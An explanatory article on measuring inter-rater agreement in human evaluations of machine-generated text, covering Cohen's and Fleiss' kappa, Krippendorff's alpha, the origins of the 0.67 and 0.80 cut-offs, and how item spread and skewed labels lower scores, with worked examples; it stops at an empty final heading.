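# Low inter-rater agreement on generated text: unreliable evaluation or a property of the task?

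## What does an agreement score measure?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people, judging the same things independently, give them the same ratings. Researchers who study text generation, in which computer programs write summaries, stories, answers or dialogue, use it to check their evaluations of the output. They report it as a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficient is often low enough that the ratings count as unreliable under rules of thumb with cut-offs at 0.67 and 0.80. Sometimes that judgment is right, and sometimes the raters disagreed because the question was hard or because competent people can differ on it.

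A rater (many papers say annotator or coder) is a person who judges texts, an item is one text or part of a text, and a criterion is the quality being judged. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (November 2026) uses a typical setup to compare several methods of getting a language model to continue a story. Three raters scored each continuation from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including relevance to the story's opening. The researchers averaged the scores for each continuation, then combined the averages over eight openings to get one figure per method.

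In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers on long-form generation and found a median of three raters and 170 items. No team calculated in advance how many items it would need. Raters gave a yes-or-no verdict in 26% of the papers, and about as often they picked the better of two texts or placed a text on a graded scale. The most common criteria were relevance, coherence, fluency and correctness. Only 46% of the papers reported any agreement figure.

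People are no longer the most common judges of generated text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Among the 2025 papers, 43% used human raters and 46% used an AI judge, a language model that rates the text. But researchers test AI judges against human ratings, as they did in 16% of the 2025 papers, so poor human ratings can undermine those tests too.

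A story has no answer key, as an addition problem does, so researchers check raters against each other. In *LLM Review* (2026), for example, nine students scored machine-written science fiction on five criteria, and their instructions told them that there are no right or wrong answers. Linguists had been used to defending their readings of a dialogue with a few examples when Carletta explained to them, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), why agreement matters. If researchers cannot show that different people agree on the judgements behind a result, nobody has a chance of replicating it.

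Some papers treat high agreement as proof of reliability. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), three evaluators rated 40 machine-written literature surveys on seven criteria. Their agreement averaged above 0.80, and the paper takes this to demonstrate that the evaluation process is reliable. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) draws the same inference from three graduate students' ratings of 80 stories, with coefficients of 0.88 for how faithfully a story conveyed its proverb and 0.83 for creativity. Those two coefficients somewhat overstate the reliability of an individual student's ratings. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that this type of intraclass correlation describes the average of the three ratings, which is steadier than a single rating.

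### Reliability and validity

"Reliable" can mean several things here. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to one text-coding program by the scholar whose name the alpha coefficient bears, separates three of them:

- Stability: one rater, shown the same items again later, repeats the same ratings.
- Reproducibility (Krippendorff also says replicability): different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, produce the same ratings.
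- Accuracy: the ratings match a standard that people already trust.

Agreement between raters measures reproducibility. It also reflects some instability in each rater's own scores, since a rater who would score a story 4 on Monday and 2 on Friday will also tend to differ from a colleague. A single round of rating cannot separate these two sources of disagreement, but having the same people rate again can, so intra-rater agreement is a useful test. Accuracy would be stronger evidence, but it requires a trusted standard, and these rarely exist for this kind of judgement. Where one does exist, there is little reason to pay raters, except to test them on a small sample. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore call reproducibility the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test.

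An agreement score measures how reproducible ratings are only if raters don't confer, work only from the written instructions, and are ordinary enough that another team could recruit similar people. Krippendorff warns that researchers inflate agreement when they recruit close acquaintances, train raters thoroughly without documenting the training, or let raters settle their doubts by consensus. These practices raise the score without making other researchers more likely to reproduce the ratings.

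Ratings are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. They compare raters to witnesses. When witnesses contradict each other, it is hard to know what happened, but two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Similarly, if two raters are asked to judge the quality of an argument and both simply reward length, they will agree closely, but their ratings will not measure argument quality.

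### Percent agreement and kappa

In a small example, two raters each mark the same ten sums right or wrong. Rater A marks five right, and Rater B marks the same five right and one more.

| | B marks right | B marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks right | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A marks wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Percent agreement is the fraction of items that the raters gave the same label. Here they match on nine sums out of ten, so it is 0.90.

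Raters who paid no attention would still agree some of the time. Carletta points out that two people labelling at random match on half the items if they use two labels equally often, and on a quarter if they use four. If there are only two labels and both people use the first one 95% of the time, they match on 90.5% of items by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). So 90% agreement might be impressive or slightly worse than chance, depending on how often the raters use each label.

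Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator of kappa is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. Cohen calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If rater A says "right" for 5 sums in 10 and rater B for 6 in 10, both would say "right" by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and both would say "wrong" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

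Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which counts the matching pairs of ratings on each item and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled labels.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whatever items they belong to. If raters differ on one item as much as the pool differs overall, the ratings carry no information about the items and alpha is 0. (It can go below 0, when raters differ more than chance would predict.)

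For the ten sums, the distance is 0 when two marks match and 1 when they differ. The raters differ on one of the ten sums, so observed disagreement is 0.10. The pool holds 20 marks, 11 "right" and 9 "wrong". There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to draw one mark and then another, and 2 × 11 × 9 = 198 of those draws give a mismatch. Expected disagreement is 198/380, or about 0.52, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.52, or about 0.81.

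Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ slightly even when two raters use unordered labels and no rating is missing, the case in which James describes them as mathematically equivalent. For the sums, alpha is 0.81 and kappa is 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff give the correct relation, which is that alpha approaches an older coefficient, Scott's pi, as the number of items grows. Pi calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's label rates separately. For the sums, pi is 0.798, so the difference from kappa is negligible, but it grows when two raters use the labels at very different rates. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa because it then counts part of a systematic difference between raters as chance, which raises the score. Artstein and Poesio say the two methods answer different questions, with pi addressing chance agreement between any two raters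 and kappa addressing chance agreement between these particular two.

A second example of the same size shows how much the correction for chance can lower a score. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two raters label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them (60%). Their pooled labels contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.44, compared with an observed 0.40. Alpha is therefore 0.095, close to the 0 that indicates chance-level agreement.

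Alpha also copes with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. Its main attraction for rating scales, though, is that researchers can choose the distance to suit the kind of rating. The standard choices are these:

- Unordered labels, such as "summary", "story" and "dialogue": the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch.
- Interval ratings, where each step on the scale is the same size: the distance is the difference squared. A 4 against a 5 counts 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts 16.
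- Ordered ratings, where 4 is better than 3 but nobody knows by how much: the distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two. Count every rating in the pool from the lower rank to the higher, subtract half of those at the two ends, and square the result.

As an example of the rule for ordered ratings, suppose the pool has nine ratings at the lowest rank, thirteen at the second and ten at the third. The lowest two ranks contain 22 ratings in total, and subtracting half of them gives a distance of 11, or 121 when squared. The lowest three ranks contain 32 ratings. Subtracting half of the 19 ratings at the lowest and third ranks gives a distance between those two of 22.5, or about 506 when squared. A rank that no rater uses adds nothing to the distance.

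The choice of distance can change alpha a good deal. Hayes and Krippendorff report an example in which five raters judged 40 newspaper articles about an election on a scale from 0 (the challenger is a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). With the distance for ordered ratings, alpha is 0.76. Treating the four points as unordered labels gives 0.48 for the same ratings, because most of the disagreements were one step apart and the unordered distance counts a one-step disagreement as much as a three-step one. An alpha for a five-point scale therefore means little unless the paper also names the distance. For story quality, the ordered distance is the safer choice, since there is no reason to think the step from "poor" to "weak" equals the step from "good" to "excellent".

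### What a low score leaves open

Published evaluations of creative text often report a low agreement coefficient alongside raw agreement that looks high. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), pairs of raters scored the quality of machine-written text from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 65% of the time and came within one point 80% of the time, yet alpha for ordered ratings was only 0.386. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.17 for ratings of ten machine-written books, but notes that 70% of ratings were within one point, so most disagreements were relatively minor.

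Ratings within one point of each other are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because raters can easily land that close by chance. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time. If they pick only 3, 4 or 5, as raters of fairly decent text might, the figure rises to 78%. Closeness on a short scale therefore needs a correction for chance as much as exact agreement does.

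The alpha of 0.17 could have several causes. The readers may have had different tastes, the instructions may have left "engagement" vague, or some readers may have been careless. The books may also have been so similar in quality that there was little difference to agree on, since a narrow spread of items or a heavy skew towards one label can lower the coefficient without any change in the raters. Alpha can't distinguish these causes because it is calculated only from the ratings and the distances between them. Two readers who misunderstood the scale can produce the same figures as two who understood it and liked different books.

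Researchers disagree about what can explain low agreement. Artstein and Poesio write that when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the data. That fits the ten sums, where one rater made a mistake on the sum they disagreed about and an answer key would show which rater it was. It fits less well with the science-fiction readers, who were told there were no wrong answers. James adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or a diversity of interpretation, and Mei and colleagues caution that agreement figures can conflate such subjectivity with unclear instructions. A low score alone is therefore not enough to determine why the raters differed.

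## Where do the cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from?

The two cut-offs come from content analysis, a research method in which people sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and other material into categories. Krippendorff discussed both numbers in a 1980 textbook on the method, and his argument for 0.80 was practical. Content analysts often want to know whether two things they have coded are correlated, for example whether newspapers write about crime in a more hostile tone than about other subjects. According to *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), Krippendorff observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when the coding has a reliability below 0.80. Carletta cites a similar remark from the same book, that researchers often cannot find an association between two variables if both have agreement below 0.7.

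The 0.67 cut-off had less support than 0.80. Krippendorff reported that content analysts drew tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80, and Artstein and Poesio point out that his book's discussion of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious". Both cut-offs therefore began as comments on what researchers in one field found workable.

### Why unreliable coding hides correlations

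Random coding errors blur both variables, so the correlation in the data comes out weaker than the true one. A standard formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first variable × reliability of the second)

Reliability here means the reliability of single ratings, which alpha estimates when the ratings are on an interval scale. If both variables have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.30 appears in the data as about 0.24. A weaker correlation is harder to tell from chance, so the researcher is more likely to miss it or will need more items to find it. The table shows this effect for a true correlation of 0.30 and the usual 5% significance test, calculated with a standard approximation.

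| Reliability of both variables | Correlation in the data | Chance of detecting it with 85 items | Items needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 80% | 85 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 71% | 105 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 60% | 134 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 45% | 192 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 28% | 347 |

With 85 items, the chance of detecting the correlation drops below one half at a reliability of about 0.71, which is close to the level where Krippendorff said associations often disappear. But the chance falls smoothly as reliability decreases, with no sudden change at 0.67 or 0.80, and the point where it becomes too low depends on the number of items. With 200 items and a reliability of 0.67, a researcher would have an 82% chance of finding the same correlation, which is higher than with 85 items and perfect coding.

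This argument assumes that the errors are random. Reidsma and Carletta stress that Krippendorff set this condition because patterned disagreement can strengthen a correlation or even create one. Suppose one rater is quick to see both crime and hostility in an article, and another is slow to see either. If each codes half the articles, the first rater's half will be coded as containing more of both, and the two variables will correlate even if they are unrelated. A high coefficient reduces this problem but does not rule it out, so Krippendorff advised analysts to look for patterns in the disagreement as well as measuring its amount.

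### How the rule reached text generation

Carletta brought the cut-offs into computational linguistics, which includes most research on text generation, in a 1996 paper urging researchers in the field to measure agreement. Krippendorff had written about alpha, whereas Carletta recommended a version of kappa for several raters. Carletta explains in a footnote that the two measures are so closely related that Krippendorff's statements about alpha also apply to kappa.

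That was reasonable for unordered labels, since the two coefficients differ so little. Artstein and Poesio mention work by Di Eugenio and Glass showing that different ways of calculating chance agreement can put the same data on opposite sides of 0.67. But they needed a lot of experimentation to construct their own example that straddled 0.80, and even then the difference was very small. The choice of coefficient matters much more with rating scales. Depending on the distance used, agreement on the ratings of election articles described earlier could be 0.76, high enough for tentative conclusions, or 0.48, which is too low even for those.

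Carletta also repeated Krippendorff's main caveat, that the acceptable level of agreement "depends entirely on what one intends to do with the coding". She added that judgements about dialogue, such as where one topic ends and the next begins, might be inherently harder than sorting newspaper articles by subject, and that it was not yet clear whether the field could reach reasonable levels of agreement.

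Computational linguists adopted the cut-offs more readily than the caveats attached to them. Artstein and Poesio describe more than a decade in which researchers in the field tried to get above 0.80 or, failing that, above 0.67. By 2008 Carletta was arguing against the rule. Reidsma and Carletta complained that people in the field often treated 0.80 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off", although most of them no longer used coded data to correlate two variables. They used it to train classifiers, programs that learn to assign the labels themselves, and disagreement affects a classifier differently from a correlation.

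### Two scales and opposite verdicts

Medical researchers have a more generous convention. Landis and Koch proposed a set of labels for kappa in 1977, and Artstein and Poesio say that many people in medicine consider them appropriate. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, print these labels alongside a summary of Krippendorff's 1980 cut-offs. Combining the two gives the following:

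| Coefficient | Krippendorff's cut-offs | Landis and Koch's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Discard | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Discard | Slight |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | Discard | Fair |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Discard | Moderate |
| 0.60 to 0.67 | Discard | Substantial |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | Tentative conclusions | Substantial |
| 0.80 to 1 | Good | Almost perfect |

So a team whose raters reach 0.45 can report "moderate" agreement or discard the data, depending on which work it cites. At 0.62, Landis and Koch would call the agreement "substantial", while Krippendorff's cut-offs would still rule out even a tentative conclusion.

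The two scales don't strictly contradict each other. Landis and Koch's labels describe how strong the agreement is, while Krippendorff's cut-offs are advice about whether to use the data. A coefficient can be moderately strong and still too low for a particular purpose. Researchers go wrong when they take a label such as "substantial agreement" as a reason to trust the ratings, because the labels were never tied to any particular use of the data.

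Krippendorff became stricter over time. Artstein and Poesio quote the 2004 edition of his textbook, where he calls even a cut-off of 0.80 "a pretty low standard". They also cite a 2002 textbook by Neuendorf, who compared several proposals and concluded that everybody would accept 0.90, most situations would allow 0.80, and people disagreed greatly about anything lower. Krippendorff's most recent advice, from 2019, appears in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the text-coding program's manual. Researchers should aim for 1, can usually accept 0.80, and should not accept anything below 0.667, the number he had first offered cautiously.

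An alpha of 0.80 can look low when translated into rater behaviour. Suppose two raters agree perfectly on some items and guess on the others, using each label about as often as they do overall. Alpha is then roughly the share of items on which they did not guess. They would score 0.80 by guessing on a fifth of the items and 0.67 by guessing on a third. Few people would be happy with an answer key if they knew the markers had guessed on a third of the questions. Real raters rarely fit this model exactly, though, and many disagreements about a text have nothing to do with guessing.

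The ATLAS.ti manual offers a similar interpretation but compares an alpha of 0.50 to tossing a coin. This is too harsh, since coin tosses would give an alpha of about 0. With two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.50 means that raters agree on 75% of items, compared with 83% for 0.67 and 90% for 0.80.

In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) describe conventions for acceptable agreement that range from a kappa just above 0.4, which they take Landis and Koch's scale to permit, to Krippendorff's 0.80, with 0.67 as a widespread compromise. They note that Krippendorff, too, expressly accepted different standards for different circumstances.

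### What a cut-off is for

Researchers use a cut-off to decide whether agreement is high enough for them to use the ratings. If the cut-off is too low, they may publish a conclusion that the ratings cannot support. If it is too high, they throw away ratings that would have answered the question, and may give up on studying anything that is hard to rate. Where to put the cut-off depends on how serious each mistake would be.

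It would be odd to demand the same coefficient for every use of ratings. Suppose a developer asks raters to score 300 bedtime stories to choose between two ways of prompting a language model. Errors on individual stories partly cancel out in the averages, and a wrong choice does little harm. But if a rater's verdict decides whether a machine-written dosage instruction reaches a patient, each verdict has to be right, and rating more instructions doesn't make up for an error on one of them. The ATLAS.ti manual advises stricter criteria if the results could put someone's life in danger.

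Coded data is often used to test whether two variables correlate, and researchers can calculate how reliable the data must be for this purpose. Geiss (2021), in *Statistical Power in Content Analysis Designs*, simulated such tests, varying the number of items, the strength of the true correlation and how coders behave when they are unsure. Geiss then looked for the lowest reliability at which the risks of a false positive (finding a correlation that isn't there) and a false negative (missing one that is) both stayed acceptable.

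For most common combinations of sample size and effect size, the old rules of thumb were about right, which suggests that Krippendorff's remarks about correlations had some basis in typical studies in the field. Outside those settings, the rules are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. A small study looking for a weak correlation may need agreement above 0.80 to have a reasonable chance of finding it, while a large study may detect a strong correlation with agreement below 0.667. Geiss suggests that researchers who expect borderline reliability, for instance because a concept is hard to measure, can compensate by planning a larger sample.

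A more recent tutorial, *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research*, applies similar reasoning to studies in which observers score people's behaviour. In its example, the researchers average the scores of two coders and need about 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. They would need about 85 if there were no measurement error. These figures are more useful to a researcher planning a study than a label such as "moderate", because they show how many more participants are needed when coders agree imperfectly.

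These calculations don't transfer directly to most evaluations of generated text, where researchers usually compare systems' average scores rather than correlate two coded variables. The general trade-off should carry over, since random rating errors also make a difference between averages harder to detect, and rating more items also makes it easier to detect. But Geiss's results don't show that 0.667 is enough to rank story generators.

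### An estimate near the cut-off

Even a well-chosen cut-off is hard to apply if the coefficient is uncertain. An alpha calculated from one sample of items estimates the raters' agreement on all the items they might have rated, and a different sample would have given a somewhat higher or lower alpha.

Hayes and Krippendorff recalculated alpha for the 40 election articles 10,000 times, each time drawing pairs of judgements at random from those the raters had made, to see how much it varied. The estimate was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80, and only about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. A project that needs an alpha of 0.80 should therefore not rely on these ratings, but one that needs 0.70 can use them with little risk.

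Papers that report only "alpha = 0.69" and conclude that the data passed the 0.67 test leave this step out. To be confident of passing, the raters need to exceed the cut-off by some margin or judge enough items to narrow the interval. The ATLAS.ti manual gives sample sizes for two coders using four equally common labels. At the 5% level, they need 81 codings to test for a minimum alpha of 0.667 and 139 to test for a minimum of 0.80.

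Some researchers instead test whether agreement is significantly better than chance, which is a much weaker requirement. With enough items, even an alpha of 0.10 would pass. Cohen, who introduced kappa, called it "trivial" to know that kappa is beyond chance, because one usually expects far more of a psychological measurement (quoted in Artstein and Poesio). Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should compare their results with perfect agreement and ask whether the shortfall is small enough to tolerate.

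### How researchers report agreement

Most human evaluations of generated text published between 2008 and 2018 reported no agreement coefficient that could be compared with a cut-off. Amidei and colleagues examined 135 papers with human evaluations from specialist conferences on text generation in that period. Only 24 (18%) reported agreement, and 16 of those appeared in the last three years.

The reports that did exist were often hard to interpret. Percent agreement was the most common measure. Nine papers used a coefficient that did not suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa for ratings on an interval scale. Almost no reports gave the number of items used to calculate the coefficient, and only five referred to a scale for interpreting it.

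Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 in the five papers that used it, with values from 0.37 to 0.90. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 in another five papers, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 in four. Since these averages are all below 0.67, Amidei and colleagues concluded that researchers who followed Krippendorff's cut-offs would have to discard most of the evaluations.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on little data. Five papers are too few to establish a typical alpha for the field, and the other 111 might have shown higher or lower agreement if they had reported it. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely reported agreement than that they rarely achieved it. Amidei and colleagues also say that the majority would fail under Landis and Koch's scale. This claim is harder to defend because the scale has no level at which researchers must discard their data, and it would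 label the average alpha "substantial" and the average Fleiss' kappa "moderate".

Reporting has probably improved since then. Mei and colleagues found a rate of 46% in their 2026 survey, up from 18%, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different sets of papers. More than half of the newer papers still gave readers no way to check.

There is still no common standard for judging agreement coefficients. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), a study of how consistently ChatGPT can sort summaries of court cases by policy topic, uses Krippendorff's cut-offs, counting values above 0.800 as reliable and values below 0.667 as insufficient. It describes values in between as "substantial agreement for tentative conclusions", although "substantial" is Landis and Koch's term. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI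 Video Models* (2026), two of the researchers independently coded 100 AI-generated videos for features such as posture, setting and whether the story moved towards recovery, and they interpreted their kappas using Landis and Koch's labels. A coefficient of 0.62 would therefore have been insufficient in the first study and substantial in the second.

Other researchers use 0.80 less strictly. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a score for how consistently a language model labels the same texts when researchers repeat or reword its instructions. It takes 0.8 from the literature on human coders as a reference point and explicitly says that this is not a pass mark. The comparison with human coders is loose, because a model that repeats its own labels under a fixed prompt shows stability, whereas Krippendorff's cut-off concerned agreement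 between different people.

*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) replaces the conventional cut-offs with minimums based on each label's role in the analysis. The researchers compared the consensus labels from two rounds of coding the same 150 responses. They required 95% agreement between rounds for the four most important labels and 90% for labels that only contributed to a result. Because percent agreement can be high by chance when a label is rare, they also reported Fleiss' kappa and two coefficients less sensitive to rare labels. Three of the four most important labels fell short of 95%, but the researchers kept them and published their agreement figures with the results.

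## How can the choice of texts alone lower the score?

Whether a coefficient passes a cut-off depends on the texts as well as the raters. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the raters' disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the expected disagreement is smaller when the ratings vary less. Two people can therefore judge with the same precision and score 0.49 on one set of stories and 0.80 on a more varied set. A low alpha may mean that the researchers chose texts that differ too little in the quality being rated, as well as that the raters were poor or the question was subjective.

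### Item spread

Suppose two raters score ten stories of similar quality from 1 to 5, and then ten stories of very different quality.

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar stories, rater A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Similar stories, rater B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Varied stories, rater A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
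| Varied stories, rater B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In both sets, the raters give the same score to two stories and differ by one point on the other eight. Observed disagreement, using the squared distance for interval ratings, is 0.80 in each set.

Expected disagreement is much lower for the similar stories. Most of their scores are 3s and 4s, so two scores drawn at random from the pool have an average squared difference of 1.56, and alpha is 1 − 0.80/1.56 = 0.49. For the varied stories, the average squared difference is 4.00, and alpha is 1 − 0.80/4.00 = 0.80.

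Artstein and Poesio trace alpha back to the analysis of variance, which makes the role of the texts explicit. With the squared distance,

alpha = 1 − (variance within items / total variance)

The variance within items, which comes from raters differing over the same story, is 0.4 in both sets. The total variance also includes the differences between stories, and it rises from 0.78 in the first set to 2.0 in the second. These two raters would need a total variance of about 1.2 to reach an alpha of 0.67, and 2.0 to reach 0.80. On a five-point scale, ratings that use all five scores equally often have a variance of 2.0.

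Evaluations of current language models will rarely produce a wide spread of ratings. A researcher who compares several strong models on the same prompts will mostly collect competent stories that deserve a 3 or a 4. Even if the raters are as precise as they would be on a mixture of good and terrible stories, their alpha will be lower. Comparing alphas from different years is also risky, because if the worst outputs disappear as models improve, alpha can fall without the raters getting any worse.

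The choice of texts can also raise the score. Suppose a researcher adds five pages of gibberish to the ten similar stories, and both raters give each gibberish page a 1. Alpha rises from 0.49 to 0.85, even though the raters haven't changed their scores for the original stories and the researcher has learned nothing new about which of those stories is best.

The 0.49 is still correct. If someone wants to rank the ten similar stories, errors of one point are a serious problem, because the stories hardly differ by more than that. Single ratings are therefore a poor guide to the ranking, and the low alpha reflects this. But it would be wrong to conclude that the raters are careless or that people cannot agree about story quality.

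### The distance between ratings

The effect of item spread depends on which distance the researcher gives alpha. For the same twenty stories, the three standard distances produce these values:

| Distance | Similar stories | Varied stories |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Ordered ratings | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Interval ratings | 0.49 | 0.80 |

With the unordered distance, the raters disagree on eight of the ten similar stories, or 80%, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only 72% of the time. Alpha is therefore below zero, even though the raters were never more than a point apart. Using more varied stories barely raises alpha, because the unordered distance counts a one-point difference as full disagreement even when both raters place a bad story near the bottom of the scale.

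A researcher who uses Fleiss' kappa chooses, perhaps without noticing, to treat every mismatch alike. A low Fleiss' kappa for scores from 1 to 5 may therefore mean little more than that the raters seldom picked exactly the same number.

The interval distance squares the gaps between ratings, so one large disagreement can outweigh many small ones. With only ten stories, a single unusual score can lower alpha sharply. If rater A had given the last of the similar stories a 5 instead of a 3, while rater B still gave it a 2, alpha for that set would have dropped from 0.49 to 0.11.

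Since the score depends so much on the distance, researchers should choose one that fits the meaning of the scale, and do so before they see the results.

### Skewed labels

A narrow spread lowers the score most when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two raters check 100 sums, most of which are correct. Both mark 95 right and 1 wrong, and they disagree on the other 4, so they agree on 96% of the sums.

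The two raters' alpha is only 0.32. Of their 200 marks, 194 are "right" and 6 are "wrong", so two marks drawn at random would differ just 5.85% of the time. The raters differed on 4% of the sums, which makes alpha 1 − 0.04/0.0585, or about 0.32. If half the sums had been wrong, the raters might have agreed on 48 right and 48 wrong and again differed on 4. Alpha would then have been 0.92.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990, in work on medical statistics. It still turns up regularly. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* tests a checklist for describing people's accounts of their own experience. When raters used it on the same accounts a second time, they repeated their answer about whether the narrator had a visual difficulty 98.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.00. (This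 was intra-rater agreement, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, treat the paradox as a defect of the coefficient. In their example, two coders decide whether each of 100 uses of "Okay" in a dialogue accepts a proposal or merely acknowledges it, and they agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 if the two labels are equally common, but −0.048 if 95% of the labels are "accept". Di Eugenio and Glass would like to conclude that the coders are in substantial agreement in both cases. They recommend also reporting twice the observed agreement minus one, which is 0.80 either way.

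But in the skewed case each coder used "acknowledge" five times, and they never used it for the same "Okay". They could have produced much the same result by writing "accept" nearly everywhere without reading the dialogue. Artstein and Poesio therefore defend the low score, because reliable coders must be able to distinguish between categories. When one category is very common, only agreement on the rare one shows whether they can.

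They also show that, with two labels and heavy skew, kappa is roughly the share of items one rater puts in the rare category that the other rater puts there too. In the example of the 100 sums, the raters used "wrong" six times between them, and two of those marks fell on the same sum. That share is a third, close to the alpha of 0.32. If the purpose of the checking was to find the wrong sums, the low score points to a real problem, because the two raters mostly flagged different ones.

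Labels can be mostly correct even when agreement on a rare label is low. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two coders who label at random, choosing one category 95% of the time, when 95% of items belong to that category. At least 85.7% of the items get the right label from both coders, although their kappa would be about zero. This could satisfy anyone who only needs mostly correct labels, but a rule of always choosing the common category could provide everything the coders did.

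Krippendorff answers the complaint about paradoxes by arguing that ratings with almost no variation provide little information about reliability. He has proposed measuring that information separately, much as researchers calculate the power of a statistical test. The example of the sums supports him. Alpha would have been −0.02 if the raters had split on the one sum they both marked wrong, and 0.56 if they had both marked one of the four disputed sums wrong. A change to one sum in a hundred can therefore move alpha from 0.32 to either chance level or what Landis and Koch would call moderate, so the 0.32 is as much a sign of missing evidence as of poor agreement.

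### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that stays high when labels are skewed. It has the same form as kappa but a different way of calculating chance agreement. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Gwet blames the paradox on kappa's formula for this quantity and replaces it with

chance agreement = (1 / (K − 1)) × sum over all labels of p × (1 − p)

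where K is the number of labels and p is the share of ratings that use a given label. The result can never exceed 0.5. For the 100 sums, p is 0.97 for "right" and 0.03 for "wrong", so chance agreement is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.058. AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), which is about 0.96.

Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 correct for chance in opposite ways when labels are skewed. With two labels, the chance agreement in AC1 is one minus that in kappa. When the labels are evenly split, both are 0.5 and the coefficients match. As one label becomes more common, the chance agreement rises towards 1 in kappa and falls towards 0 in AC1. AC1 therefore corrects for chance least when indiscriminate raters would agree most. Two people who marked 97% of the sums "right" at random, without reading any, would match on about 94%, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.94.

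A supporter of AC1 could answer that real raters do read the sums, and that when almost all the sums are easy and correct, most of the agreement is genuine. Statisticians have not resolved this disagreement about what "chance" means. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that experts disagree about whether an estimate of chance agreement should depend on the number of categories, the skew or the difficulty of the task. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results for the same data.

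There are also practical objections to AC1. A 2025 review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, cautions that AC1 cannot be compared with kappa and that Landis and Koch's labels do not apply to it. A team that switches from kappa to AC1 and then calls its result "almost perfect" is using a label designed for kappa. James notes that recent language studies with very skewed labels have reported AC1 alongside kappa, which is more informative than substituting one for the other. A large gap between the two shows that the labels are skewed and that the result depends heavily on how chance agreement is defined.

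### Skew as an explanation in real evaluations

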